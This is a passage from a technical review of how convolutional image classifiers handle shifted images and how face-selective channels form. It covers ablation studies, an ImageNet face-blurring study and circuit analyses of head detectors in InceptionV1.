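Even when single units tolerate a change in position, the network's classification may still change. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) moved 1,000 ImageNet pictures by one pixel and counted how often a network's top prediction changed. They tested several networks newer than AlexNet. In one version, they cut a square from the photograph, resized it to fit the network's input, and then moved the square by one pixel. In another, they shrank the whole photograph to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it there.

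The results depended on both the pictures and the copy of the network. One widely used copy of ResNet50, a network with 50 layers, changed its prediction for 14% of the crops and 29% of the shrunken pictures. Another copy did so for 6% and 20%. In both cases the shift was too small for a person to notice. Filling in the black background with colours from the photograph did not remove the effect, so the background was not the main cause. When the embedded picture was nearly as large as the network's normal input, the rate fell to about 10%.

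Azulay and Weiss argue that training on randomly cropped photographs teaches networks to ignore small shifts only in pictures like those in the training set. In ImageNet's photographs of Tibetan terriers, for example, the dog's face is almost always large and central. Networks were hardly sensitive to a one-pixel shift in test images that closely resembled training images, but the rate of sensitivity approached 30% for the least typical images.

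Photographers' habits in placing faces probably limit a conv5 channel less than they limit the fully connected layers. The channel applies the same filter at every position, so a face anywhere in a training photograph helps to train it, while the fully connected layers need examples at each position. The bias towards large, close-up faces affects both.

Azulay and Weiss also trained classifiers on the activations of intermediate layers. With early layers, a one-pixel shift changed the answer less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with depth. This doesn't necessarily contradict Pospisil and colleagues' finding that tolerance rises with depth, because the two studies measured different things in different networks. TI compares preferences across hundreds of shapes, so the response to any one shape can change a lot even when the correlation is 0.9. A tiny change can flip the predicted class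 if two classes are almost tied. Yosinski and colleagues had seen something similar with camera input, where conv5 stayed stable while the predicted class kept changing.

### Blurring before skipping

Azulay and Weiss attribute much of the instability to subsampling, which keeps only every second or fourth position. Suppose each unit in a channel responds only when an eye is exactly at the centre of its receptive field. If the layer has a unit at every pixel, one of them always responds to the eye. If it keeps only the units at even pixels, none responds when the eye is on an odd pixel.

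Because conv5's units are spaced 16 pixels apart, convolution guarantees a matching response for only one in 256 whole-pixel shifts. A less selective unit is less affected, because an eye slightly off centre still produces a response in neighbouring units. By the sampling theorem from signal processing, samples preserve a signal completely if they are at least twice as frequent as its fastest variation. When a channel meets this condition, the total activity over its grid stays the same under any shift, even though the individual activations change.

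Max pooling seems as if it should help, since it ignores small movements within each window. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, shows with a row of eight numbers why it often doesn't:

0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1

Taking the maximum of each successive pair in the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row moves by one place, with the number that falls off one end returning at the other, the result changes from this alternating pattern to a constant 1, 1, 1, 1.

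To fix this, Zhang separates pooling into two steps. The first takes the maximum at every position, which gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, and this row moves when the input moves. The second discards every second number, which causes the damage. Zhang therefore blurs the row before the second step, replacing each number with a quarter of its left neighbour, half of itself and a quarter of its right neighbour. Keeping every second number now gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original row and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 for the shifted one. The two still differ, but by much less than they do without the blur.

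Zhang retrained several networks with blurred pooling, then measured how often each gave the same class to two differently shifted versions of an ImageNet photograph. Ordinary AlexNet did so 78.2% of the time. With the strongest blur, this rose to 82.5%, while accuracy stayed at about 56.6%. ResNet50 improved from 89.2% to 91.3%. Blurred pooling adds little computation.

A rectifier can undo the benefit of blurring before subsampling. In an example from Azulay and Weiss, a single spike is blurred and then subsampled. Depending on the spike's position, the result is either 0, 4, 4, 0 or 1, 6, 1, 0. Both add up to 8, but a rectifier with a bias of −5 turns the first into all zeros and the second into 0, 1, 0, 0. In their tests, networks with blurred pooling still changed their prediction about 15% of the time when a small embedded picture moved by one pixel.

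Removing subsampling altogether solves the problem. Azulay and Weiss trained an AlexNet-style network without it on tiny photographs, and shifting the photographs did not change the network's predictions. Its accuracy was about the same as the ordinary version's, around 80%, but computing every position takes too much computation to be practical for larger images.

### Position leaking in from the borders

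Zero padding at an image's edges gives a filter some information about absolute position, which shared weights should make it ignore. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, found that a network can use this information to locate things. They placed the same picture in the upper left or lower right corner of a larger image and tested whether a network with a single 5 by 5 filter could distinguish the two. The network classified every image correctly, even though it took the maximum over the whole grid, which should have discarded the location.

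This is possible because a filter can shift numbers off the edge of the grid. If a filter is three cells wide and only its right-hand weight is not zero, it copies each number one cell to the left, and the leftmost column is lost. A second such layer loses the next column, and in a deep network the effect can reach far into the image. Kayhan and van Gemert found that ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, could still learn to distinguish the two locations with a 128-pixel border around them. With its convolutional weights frozen after ImageNet training, it could do so only with narrower borders, though still wider than with random weights. Ordinary training on ImageNet therefore produces filters that carry information about position.

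In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) tested this more directly. They froze networks trained on ImageNet and trained one small convolutional layer to predict, from the networks' activations, how far to the right each point lay. The predictions correlated with the true positions at 0.74 for VGG-16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152. Without a network underneath, the correlation was only 0.01. The networks' correlations were slightly higher for a black image, which contains no clue to position. In a follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and Jia (2021) found that networks encode position because of the zeros padded around the edge and do not encode it without padding.

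Zeros added beyond the image's edge could make a face channel respond differently to the same face near the top and bottom of a photograph, even though the channel applies the same filter at every position. In AlexNet's conv5, only the central 5 by 5 units of the 13-by-13 grid have receptive fields wholly inside the image. The added zeros can affect the other 144 units.

### Invariance learned from data

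The random-weights test of Pospisil and colleagues showed that training matters for single units. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, asked whether a whole network can recognise an object in a position where it never saw that object during training. They shrank pictures of objects, clothes or handwritten characters to 50 by 50 pixels and placed them at the left edge of a black image 224 pixels wide. They trained a network to sort these pictures into ten classes, then tested it on the same pictures all over the image, so that only the change of position could cause a failure.

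AlexNet and VGG-16 performed at chance in this test when they started from random weights, though both had learned the pictures at the left edge almost perfectly. Starting from weights trained on ImageNet greatly improved the results for every network. In a further experiment with 26 handwritten letters, VGG-16 recognised 84% of the moved letters after ImageNet training and 5% without it, where chance was 4%. ImageNet contains photographs, not isolated letters, so the tolerance had carried over to very different pictures.

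Biscione and Bowers suspected that this tolerance came from the random crops used in ImageNet training, which show the network the same object in different places. Training on simple pictures sometimes had the same effect if each picture appeared all over the image. When the researchers instead divided the image into nine areas and trained the network on a different pair of letters in each, it recognised letters only in their own area, even though the letters together covered the whole image. Each object had to appear in many places during training for the network to recognise objects regardless of position.

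Further training at one location could also destroy the tolerance, so accuracy afterwards might underestimate what a network had learned. Biscione and Bowers therefore also compared activations directly in the layer before the output. Let T be the average similarity between the activations for an object and for a shifted copy of it, and U the average similarity for two different objects in the two places. Their score is

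I = (T − U) / (1 − U).

The correction matters because some untrained networks respond almost identically to everything. If T is 0.95 and U is 0.94, the responses to shifted copies are very similar, but I is only 0.17. Untrained networks almost always scored below 0.2. After training on moving objects, they averaged 0.83 on kinds of pictures they had not seen.

Differences between the tests explain much of the apparent conflict between this result and Azulay and Weiss's view that networks learn invariance only for pictures like those in the training set. A network that sorts isolated objects into ten or 26 classes can still answer correctly when its activations change moderately. ImageNet has a thousand classes, many of them similar breeds of dog, so a small change in the activations is often enough to change the answer. A network can therefore learn to recognise objects across the whole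 image and still sometimes change its answer when an object moves by a pixel.

### Shift sensitivity in newer networks

Later networks did better, but size and training data alone did not solve the problem. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) moved the crop taken from a larger photograph by one pixel, so that one column of pixels left the picture and a new one entered on the other side, as when a camera turns slightly. For DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabelled images, at least one such shift changed the predicted class for about 7% of images. They also used the network's activations to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class, and a one-pixel shift could change the result for 38% of images. This test is strict because several of the 1,300 pictures may be almost equally similar.

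Vision transformers have the same weakness. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, found that two sizes of one transformer kept their prediction after a random whole-pixel shift for 83.7% and 91.4% of images. They then redesigned the network so that the outputs of its subsampling, rectifier-like steps and attention shift along with the image. This raised both figures above 99% with nearly the same accuracy. In these tests, pixels shifted off one edge reappeared at the opposite edge. With more realistic shifts, the new version was more stable than the original but still changed some predictions. Training the larger version took 487 hours instead of 69.

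A simpler change helps with large shifts. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) moved ImageNet pictures by up to 50 pixels in each direction. VGG-16's accuracy was on average 9 percentage points lower than for centred pictures. When they replaced most of its fully connected layers with an average over each channel's grid, the loss fell to 6 points. Adding such averages at several depths reduced it to 5. Some sensitivity to position remained in separate experiments with handwritten digits, where accuracy rose and fell regularly with the shift, in cycles that matched the size of the pooling window.

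These results show which mistakes to avoid when testing a face channel, but not how one behaves, because they all concern a network's final answer or its overall activations.

### How to test a face channel

A test of channel 151, or any other conv5 face channel in AlexNet, should start with the central unit, because its receptive field contains no padding. Faces about 60 pixels high are small enough to be shifted around inside that field. They should all be the same size, because tolerance of size should be tested separately.

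Testing every whole-pixel shift from 0 to 32 pixels in all four directions covers two full steps of conv5's 16-pixel spacing. On a plain background, shifts of exactly 16 and 32 pixels should move the response without changing it, so these two shifts only check that the software works.

The faces need controls that share some of their properties:

- the same faces with their parts rearranged, which almost eliminated the response of face cells in monkeys
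- clocks, plates and other round objects with marks on them
- animal faces, scored separately from human ones
- hands, shoulders and clothes, which often accompany faces in photographs
- empty backgrounds, to show how much of the response has nothing to do with the object

Each object should appear on plain grey and on several photographs. In one series, the object should move while the background stays still, as when a person crosses a room. In another, the whole picture should move, as when a camera turns. Cropping the second series from a larger photograph avoids the artificial edges that black borders or wrapped pixels create. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues instead tiled copies of the picture before shifting it, which avoids black borders but puts unrelated parts of the picture next to each other.

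At each position, the researcher should record the central unit's response before and after the rectifier, and the whole 13-by-13 grid. The researcher should use the responses before the rectifier to calculate the position-correlation function and TI, first for all the pictures together and then for the faces alone, because a unit could keep a general preference for faces while its preferences among faces changed completely. The activations after the rectifier show how many faces and controls exceed a fixed threshold, which should be set using centred pictures that are not part of the test.

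Repeating the same measurements on several copies of the network with random starting weights would show how much tolerance the architecture provides. Researchers have since run position tests on face-selective units in untrained networks.

A weaker response to an off-centre face would not be evidence against tolerance if responses to the controls weakened in proportion. A change in the predicted class would not be evidence against it either, because the prediction depends on three more layers. A 32-pixel shift moves about half of a 60-pixel face outside the region, roughly 70 pixels wide, that most affects a typical unit at this depth, so a poor result at that distance would be weak evidence against tolerance.

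Smaller shifts reveal more about whether the channel detects faces reliably, because its units are 16 pixels apart. Away from the edges, a face is therefore never more than 8 pixels, horizontally or vertically, from the centre of the nearest unit's receptive field. If rearranged faces or clocks activated a unit more strongly than real faces within those 8 pixels, the channel would fail to detect faces reliably at some positions between its units. If they did so only at 16 pixels, the single unit would not be invariant to position, but the channel could still find faces anywhere away from the edges, because a neighbouring unit would be better placed to respond.

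## 2018 to 2024: removing units and blurring faces to see what the classifier needs

If face channels form because faces help to tell ImageNet's classes apart, switching off a face channel should cause mistakes on classes whose photographs often contain people. Hiding the faces in the photographs should also make the network somewhat less accurate. Researchers have tried both kinds of experiment since 2018. The results are hard to interpret because a network can lose something it was using and still classify nearly as many images correctly.

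### Switching off a channel

To ablate a channel, a researcher sets its output to zero for every image, leaves the other weights alone and measures the accuracy again. Unlike Zeiler and Fergus's grey square, ablation doesn't alter the photograph, so any change in the classifier's answer comes from the missing channel.

A channel's information can be important even if removing the channel has little effect. Suppose a network has two face channels, each with an activation of 2 for a certain photograph. Each adds twice its activation to the score for "bow tie", giving a total of 8, and the best rival class scores 3. Removing either channel lowers the "bow tie" score to 4, which still wins, so someone who tested the channels one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Removing both lowers the score to 0, and "bow tie" loses.

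Averaging over classes can also hide an effect. In a network with 365 classes, if removing a channel lowers one class's accuracy by 23 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by only 23/365, or 0.06 points.

A large effect is also ambiguous. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out that ablation removes a unit from a network whose other weights developed with that unit in place. The damage shows that the trained network uses the unit, but a network trained without it might have found another way to do the same job.

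### Do selective units matter more?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They used a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. In the convolutional networks, a unit is a whole channel. They measured each unit's class selectivity (its CCMAS for the class with the highest average activation), then ablated the units one by one and recorded how much each ablation raised the loss on test images.

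Removing a more selective unit did not clearly do more damage. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where the negative relationship came mostly from the early layers. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective channels did no more harm than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 copies of the CIFAR-10 network. The five most accurate on new images withstood the removal of channels better than the five least accurate. They warned that methods based on highly selective units, including activation maximization, may be misleading.

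This seriously challenges the habit of explaining a network by its most striking units, but it bears on face channels only indirectly. Morcos and colleagues stress that they measured selectivity for classes, not features, and a face is a feature shared by many classes. On this measure, as on informedness, a perfect face detector looks like an imperfect groom detector. Faces appear in 97.5% of groom photographs and about 17% of photographs from other classes, so a detector that outputs 1 for photographs with a face and 0 for all others has a class selectivity of about (0.975 − 0.17)/(0.975 + 0.17), or 0.70.

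The other difficulty is the averaging. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with AlexNet and an 18-layer ResNet, each trained once on ImageNet and once on images of 365 kinds of scene. They recorded the change in accuracy separately for each class. Their units are also whole channels.

One conv5 channel in the scene version of AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. An average drop of 0.2 points over 365 classes is about 73 points in total, so these two classes account for about half of it. Removing a waterfall channel lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. In the ImageNet version, removing a channel for trade signs on a white background lowered accuracy most on ambulances,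 tow trucks and pop bottles. That channel is more like a face channel than the bed channel is, because it responds to something that several otherwise unrelated classes share.

For more than half of the conv5 channels in the scene network, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 percentage points. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, since some class will always do badly by chance. But each class had 200 test photographs, so a 10-point drop means 20 extra mistakes, and the classes that lost the most accuracy matched what appeared in the images that activated the channels most strongly. Zhou and colleagues also rotated the layer's axes at random and removed the new directions one at a time. This lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class less than removing real channels did, even though the worst class was picked in the same way.

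The two studies are therefore compatible. In Zhou and colleagues' scene network, removing a more selective channel hurt overall accuracy less but hurt accuracy on one particular class more. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found a similar mixture, with some units important for most classes, some for only a few and some for none.

Selectivity is still a poor guide to which class depends most on a channel. Martin's doctoral thesis, *Selectivity in Neural Networks* (2021), found that the class for which a unit matters most is rarely the class for which it is most selective. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which scene class would lose the most accuracy when a channel was removed, based on how well the channel matched each visual concept. On networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 38.7% of the time, which is far better than guessing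 among 365 classes but still wrong more often than not. So channel 151's selectivity for faces doesn't show that removing it would most reduce accuracy on the groom or wig classes.

The usefulness explanation leaves open why the response to faces is concentrated in a single channel. Such concentration depends at least partly on how the network is trained. Zhou and colleagues retrained the scene network with dropout, switching off a random half of the conv5 channels at each training step so that no channel could depend on any other being active. Single ablations in conv5 became much less harmful to any one class, far fewer conv5 channels matched a recognisable concept, and accuracy was 2 points lower. Ablations in conv4 became more harmful.

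### Removing channels in groups

Removing several channels at once gets around redundancy. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* reports that an earlier study did this and found selectivity mildly beneficial, although it had confirmed Morcos and colleagues' result for single units. Zhou and colleagues removed the channels that mattered most to a class, one after another. Accuracy on that class fell by about 28% on average after five channels and by over 40% after ten, while removing the same number of random channels made almost no difference.

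In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) took this further in VGG-16, again trained on 365 kinds of scene. For each class, they ranked the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt performance on the training photographs. They then removed groups of channels and tested the network on other photographs without retraining it. The test for a single class mixed its photographs with an equal number of others, so a network that never answered "ski resort" would score 50% on the ski resort test.

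| Channels removed | Ski resort or not (%) | All 365 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| The other 492 | 77.7 | 2.1 |

Removing only the top four channels, which respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, lowered the ski resort score to 64.0%. Removing each class's 20 most important channels lowered the average score across classes to 53.0%. Keeping those 20 and removing the rest lowered the original average by only 3.6 points.

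The channels that best matched a visual concept tended to be among the most important for many classes. If the usefulness explanation is right, a face channel would be one of these, since it should help a little in recognizing everything that people wear, hold or sit in. Several of the 512 channels matched "head", so a researcher who removed just one of them could easily underestimate what heads contribute. Bau and colleagues did not report the effect of removing all the head channels at once.

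### Training a network not to be selective

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked whether a network needs selective units in the first place, which ablation can't answer. They changed the training instead. Class selectivity is a smooth function of the activations, so they could add it to the loss:

loss = classification loss − α · S

where S is the average class selectivity, taken over the channels of each layer and then over the layers. With a negative α, training penalises selectivity, and with a positive α it rewards it. They trained 20 copies of each network at each setting.

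In an 18-layer ResNet trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, setting α to −1 lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. Even at a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was no worse than in the ordinary network. A 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 lost no accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and only about 2 percentage points when it fell by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every setting tested on Tiny ImageNet, to about 25% at the strongest settings.

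A network could reduce the penalty by rotating its axes, which would keep the same class information in mixtures of channels. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the mixtures with the highest selectivity. In all but the last two convolutional layers, they could recover less selectivity as the penalty grew stronger, so the networks had not simply moved it into mixtures of channels. In the last two, the recoverable selectivity hardly changed.

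The result weakens the strong version of the usefulness explanation, that a good classifier must form selective units. It is still consistent with the weaker version, that ordinary training tends to form them because they are one convenient way to lower the loss. They may be especially convenient early in training, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that class selectivity is important for learning during the first passes through the data. Leavitt and Morcos, like Morcos and colleagues before them, manipulated selectivity for classes and did not measure responses to faces.

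### Blurring every face in ImageNet

Researchers can also remove faces from the images instead of removing the channel from the classifier. Yang and colleagues did this to protect privacy, not to study face units. They ran a commercial face detector over all 1,431,093 images in the ImageNet challenge, including the validation and test images, and crowd workers then corrected its boxes. They found 562,626 faces in 243,198 images, or 17% of the total.

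The faces are very unevenly distributed across classes. They appear in more than half of the images in 106 classes and in more than a quarter in 216. Among broader groups, faces appear in 58.9% of clothing images, 47.6% of musical instrument images and 35.3% of wheeled vehicle images, but in only 1.8% of insect images and 1.7% of bird images. A face in a photograph therefore multiplies the odds that it shows clothing rather than a bird by about 35. These counts show that faces carry information about the classes, which must be true for the usefulness explanation to hold.

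Yang and colleagues then trained 15 kinds of network from scratch, three times each, on the original images, on images with blurred faces, and on images with a plain grey patch over each face. They tested each network on images treated the same way as its training set. The table gives the percentage of images for which the top prediction was correct.

| Network | Original | Faces blurred | Faces covered |
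|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.0 | 55.8 | 55.5 |
| VGG-16 | 71.7 | 70.8 | 70.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.5 | 75.0 | 74.9 |
| Average of all 15 | 70.0 | 69.4 | 69.1 |

The accuracy AlexNet loses when faces are blurred is within the variation between training runs. Even if the average loss of 0.7 points (before rounding) came entirely from the 17% of images with faces, accuracy on those images would drop by only about 4 points. *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (2021) describes an AlexNet trained only on images without faces, which also reached a typical accuracy of 57.3%, though on 736 classes instead of 1,000.

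Some classes lost far more. Top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among the classifier's five best guesses) fell by 8.9 points for harmonicas, 8.7 for masks and 6.0 for snorkels. People hold or wear all three against the face, and between a quarter and a third of the object's bounding box lies inside a face box, so blurring the face also blurs part of the object. The losses may therefore have little to do with faces as a clue, even though a face channel might be expected to help with these classes. A cleaner test would look at classes such as seat belts or volleyballs, where the face and the object are usually apart.

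The largest changes in the top prediction are even harder to attribute to blurring human faces. Accuracy on Eskimo dogs fell by 12.8 points and accuracy on Siberian huskies rose by 16.9, although most of these images contain no person. The two breeds look almost identical, and the retrained networks labeled more of these dogs as huskies. When five guesses were allowed, accuracy on both classes changed by less than half a point. The same caution applies to ablation studies that report only the worst-hit class.

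### How much the blurring proves

Faces could still explain why a channel for them forms, even though they add less than a point of accuracy. The experiment measures what faces add to everything else in the picture, after the network has had a full course of training to make up for their absence. Hair, the outline of the head, shoulders and clothes all remained visible, and most of them also indicate that a person is present. Training strengthens the response to a face if that reduces the error on the current photograph, even when other clues could replace the face.

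The treatment may have left signs of a face that a network could learn to use. A grey patch at head height above a pair of shoulders reliably indicates a face, and blurring leaves the skin colour and rough shape. Animal faces mostly stayed sharp because crowd workers deleted most of the boxes that the software had wrongly drawn around them. In one check of 50 gorilla images, they reduced these boxes from 32 to 7. The images would therefore still have contained many examples from which a network could learn a channel like 151, which responds to both human and animal faces.

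Yang and colleagues tested how well the retrained networks could learn about faces, but did not look for face channels in them. They continued the training on 5,000 portraits labelled with attributes such as smiling or wearing glasses. AlexNet scored 55.5 after ordinary ImageNet training, 50.7 after training on blurred faces and 41.8 with no earlier training, so blurring removed about a third of the benefit of ImageNet training. But six of the eight networks they tried scored slightly or considerably higher after blurred training than after ordinary training. All the networks could also have learned their face features from the portraits, so the scores are weak evidence about whether those features form during blurred training.

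### Removing the face units themselves

Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained one network both to name individual people from their faces and to classify objects. The network developed largely separate systems for the two tasks. Removing the filters that mattered most for faces hurt face recognition much more than object recognition, and the reverse held for the filters that mattered most for objects. But this network was trained with face labels, which directly rewarded face units. The result shows that a network can separate the two tasks without being designed to, but it provides little evidence about why a face channel forms when no class requires one.

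Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, came closer to that case. They trained an AlexNet on ImageNet's photographs without labels. The training made the network's outputs for two distorted copies of the same photograph agree, while keeping its output numbers from duplicating one another. They then froze the network and trained a single layer on top to sort images into the 1,000 classes. This layer had few large weights, and the right class was among its top five predictions for 61.5% of images.

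To find face-selective units, the researchers used a localizer set of grey pictures and kept the units that responded significantly more to faces than to any other category (bodies, scenes, objects, words and scrambled images). They treated each position in a channel's grid as a separate unit. Then they set the face-selective units in all seven layers to zero.

Removing the face units lowered five-guess accuracy by an average of 53.2 points in the ten classes most affected. Prince and colleagues picked these classes using half of the validation images and measured the loss on the other half, so chance in the selection doesn't inflate the figure. Removing the scene-selective units instead raised accuracy on the same ten classes by 2.4 points. Across all 1,000 classes, those that had activated the face units more strongly before the removal tended to lose more accuracy (the correlation between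 activation and change in accuracy was −0.61). Removing equal numbers of random units produced no such pattern.

Seat belts and cradles were among the most affected classes, as expected from the usefulness explanation, since their photographs often show people. Several others were dog breeds, so the face units evidently help the classifier recognise dogs too, even though ImageNet's dog photographs need not contain a human face.

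The damage is far greater than Yang and colleagues saw. Prince and colleagues removed many units at once, in every layer, and did not let the network adapt, whereas the networks trained on blurred images could learn to rely on other clues from the start. A trained network can therefore depend heavily on its face units for certain classes, even if a network trained without clear faces would do almost as well.

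Prince and colleagues also found face-selective units in an AlexNet trained with class labels, but they did their main lesions in the network trained without labels. Its face units formed before any class labels were used, so they cannot have formed because they helped to name seat belts or dogs. They could only have helped the network tell one photograph from another. If usefulness is to explain the face units in both networks, faces must be useful for distinguishing photographs in general, and labeling ImageNet images is only one of the tasks that benefit from detecting them.

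## 2020 to 2026: how head detectors are built from simpler features

Ablation shows what a classifier loses without a channel, but not how the channel comes to respond to heads. The explanation must be in the weights, but beyond the first layer, interpreting a weight requires knowing what its input channel responds to. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) therefore identified what the channels in neighbouring layers respond to, then interpreted the weights between them. They call a set of channels and their connecting weights a circuit.

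Their network was InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. It has three ordinary convolutional layers, conv2d0 to conv2d2, followed by nine blocks, mixed3a to mixed5b. Each block runs filters of several sizes in parallel branches. The network has about 10,000 channels, which the team calls neurons. By the time of Olah's 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, they understood about 3,000 of them quite well. Their most detailed example of a head detector is for dogs.

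### From edges to eyes and fur

*An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) sorts the 1,056 channels of the first five layers into families. Most conv2d0 channels respond to edges or colour contrasts. Many edge filters come in pairs with opposite signs, so the two respond to opposite arrangements of light and dark. Some conv2d1 channels have positive weights from both filters in a pair, so they respond to an edge whichever side is lighter. This is a first step towards detecting a face whether it is lighter or darker than its background.

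Short lines and tiny curves appear in conv2d2. In mixed3a, some channels combine early curves and circles into small circles and eyes. Mixed3b has channels that detect fur parting in a particular direction, as hair does on a head. These channels take their input from simpler fur channels in mixed3a. Mixed3b also has the first crude detectors for very small heads.

The weights for curves are the easiest to read. A curve channel in mixed3b has a 5 by 5 grid of weights from each earlier curve channel. When the earlier channel responds to the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, so the later channel sums the responses to short stretches of curve along the path of a longer one. The weights from channels that respond to the opposite orientation are negative along the same path.

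Network Dissection labels can be misleading at this stage. One mixed3b channel matched "cat" best, but it appears to respond to whiskers that point left. This feature is useful for building a cat detector, but the label doesn't identify it.

### How weights encode the layout of a head

A filter has a separate weight for each position in its window, so it can require one part to be above, below or beside another. InceptionV1 has a car channel in mixed4c with positive weights for windows at the top and for wheels at the bottom. An invented head filter could use the same arrangement for eyes and a snout:

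```
weights for eyes     weights for snout
+1  +1  +1           −1  −1  −1
 0   0   0            0   0   0
−1  −1  −1           +1  +1  +1
```

Suppose each part activates one cell with a strength of 1. An upright head has two eyes in the top row and a snout in the bottom row, so the sum is 3. An upside-down head gives −3, which the rectifier turns into 0. If the snout moves one cell sideways, the sum is still 3, because the weights are equal along the row. The filter's response therefore depends on the vertical order of the parts but not on small sideways shifts.

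Heads seen from the side are harder to detect, because a snout to the left of the neck and a snout to the right of it are both correct. InceptionV1 handles the two cases separately, in a circuit spanning four layers from mixed3b to mixed4c. One pathway responds to dog heads that face left, and a mirrored pathway responds to heads that face right. Some channels in each pathway detect a head with a neck and respond only when the head is on the correct side of the neck. At each step, the channels of one pathway have negative weights to those of the other, so strong evidence for a left-facing head weakens the response to a right-facing one. Later channels have positive weights from both pathways and respond to a head facing either way.

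Four inputs are enough to show why this is better than ignoring the layout. Let a snout or a neck be present (1) or absent (0) on the left or right of the window:

- L = max(0, snout left + neck right − snout right − neck left − 1)
- R = max(0, snout right + neck left − snout left − neck right − 1)
- H = L + R

For comparison, a unit J adds up snouts and necks wherever they are and subtracts 1.

| In the window | L | R | H | J |
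|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snout left, neck right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Snout right, neck left | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Snout and neck both on the left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A snout and a neck on each side | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

H and J tolerate a change of pose, but only H rejects the wrong arrangements. In the last row, evidence for each direction cancels evidence for the other, so Olah and colleagues compare the circuit to an exclusive "or". They had expected gradient descent to produce something more like J.

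The weights at the joining step also depend on position. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows that the weights from the left-facing channel are roughly a mirror image of those from the right-facing one. The areas of positive weight extend from the centre in different directions, so the later channel's response is aligned with the snout whichever way the head faces. The architecture doesn't provide mirrored copies of filters, so training must have produced both sets of weights.

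### How well the evidence supports the circuit

The evidence is strongest for low-level features such as curves. The team studied the curve channels using synthetic images, photographs that activated them to many different degrees, drawn curves of every orientation, and rotated photographs that activated one channel after another. They also wrote a short program that filled in hand-designed weights for several hundred channels across five layers, and the resulting curve detectors behaved much like the trained ones. If the team had badly misread the trained weights, the hand-designed version should have failed.

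Nobody on the team rebuilt the dog-head circuit in this way. Olah raises two alternative explanations for one of its channels, number 409 in mixed4b. It might be a snout detector with a large receptive field, or it might respond to a kind of fur that grows only on heads. Activation maximization produced a picture with a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as on a head, which counts against both explanations. But the picture doesn't rule out a fairly strong response to a snout alone.

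The most direct evidence for the separate pathways is an ablation. Removing the channel for a right-facing head and neck made the network misclassify animals that faced right. Animals facing left are a useful comparison, because the removal should affect them much less if the two pathways separate the cases.

Two simplifications make the circuit look neater than it is. First, parts of a head also influence the later head channels without passing through either pathway. Second, many of InceptionV1's larger filters follow a small layer that reduces the number of channels. Olah and colleagues multiplied the filters' weights by the small layer's to get a single readable grid, which ignores the rectifier between them.

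### What is missing for human faces

Neither essay traces a human face back through the weights to eyes, a nose and a mouth. The closest example is a pair of channels for a person beside an animal, one with the person on the left and one with the person on the right. The weights from channels for people are positive on the person's side and negative on the other, and the weights from channels for dogs are mostly the reverse. These weights show how the network uses its evidence for people, but not where that evidence comes from. Olah and colleagues also found human and dog versions of the same feature, which suggests the two kinds of head may share a design.

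In *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024) give indirect evidence from AlexNet about human faces seen from the side. They rendered 25 faces from nine angles, from one profile to the other, and measured how much each layer's activations differed between each pair of views. They then calculated an index that is high when a layer distinguishes a profile from a frontal view but responds similarly to left and right profiles. The average index was below 0.1 in all the convolutional layers and above 0.6 from the first fully connected layer onwards.

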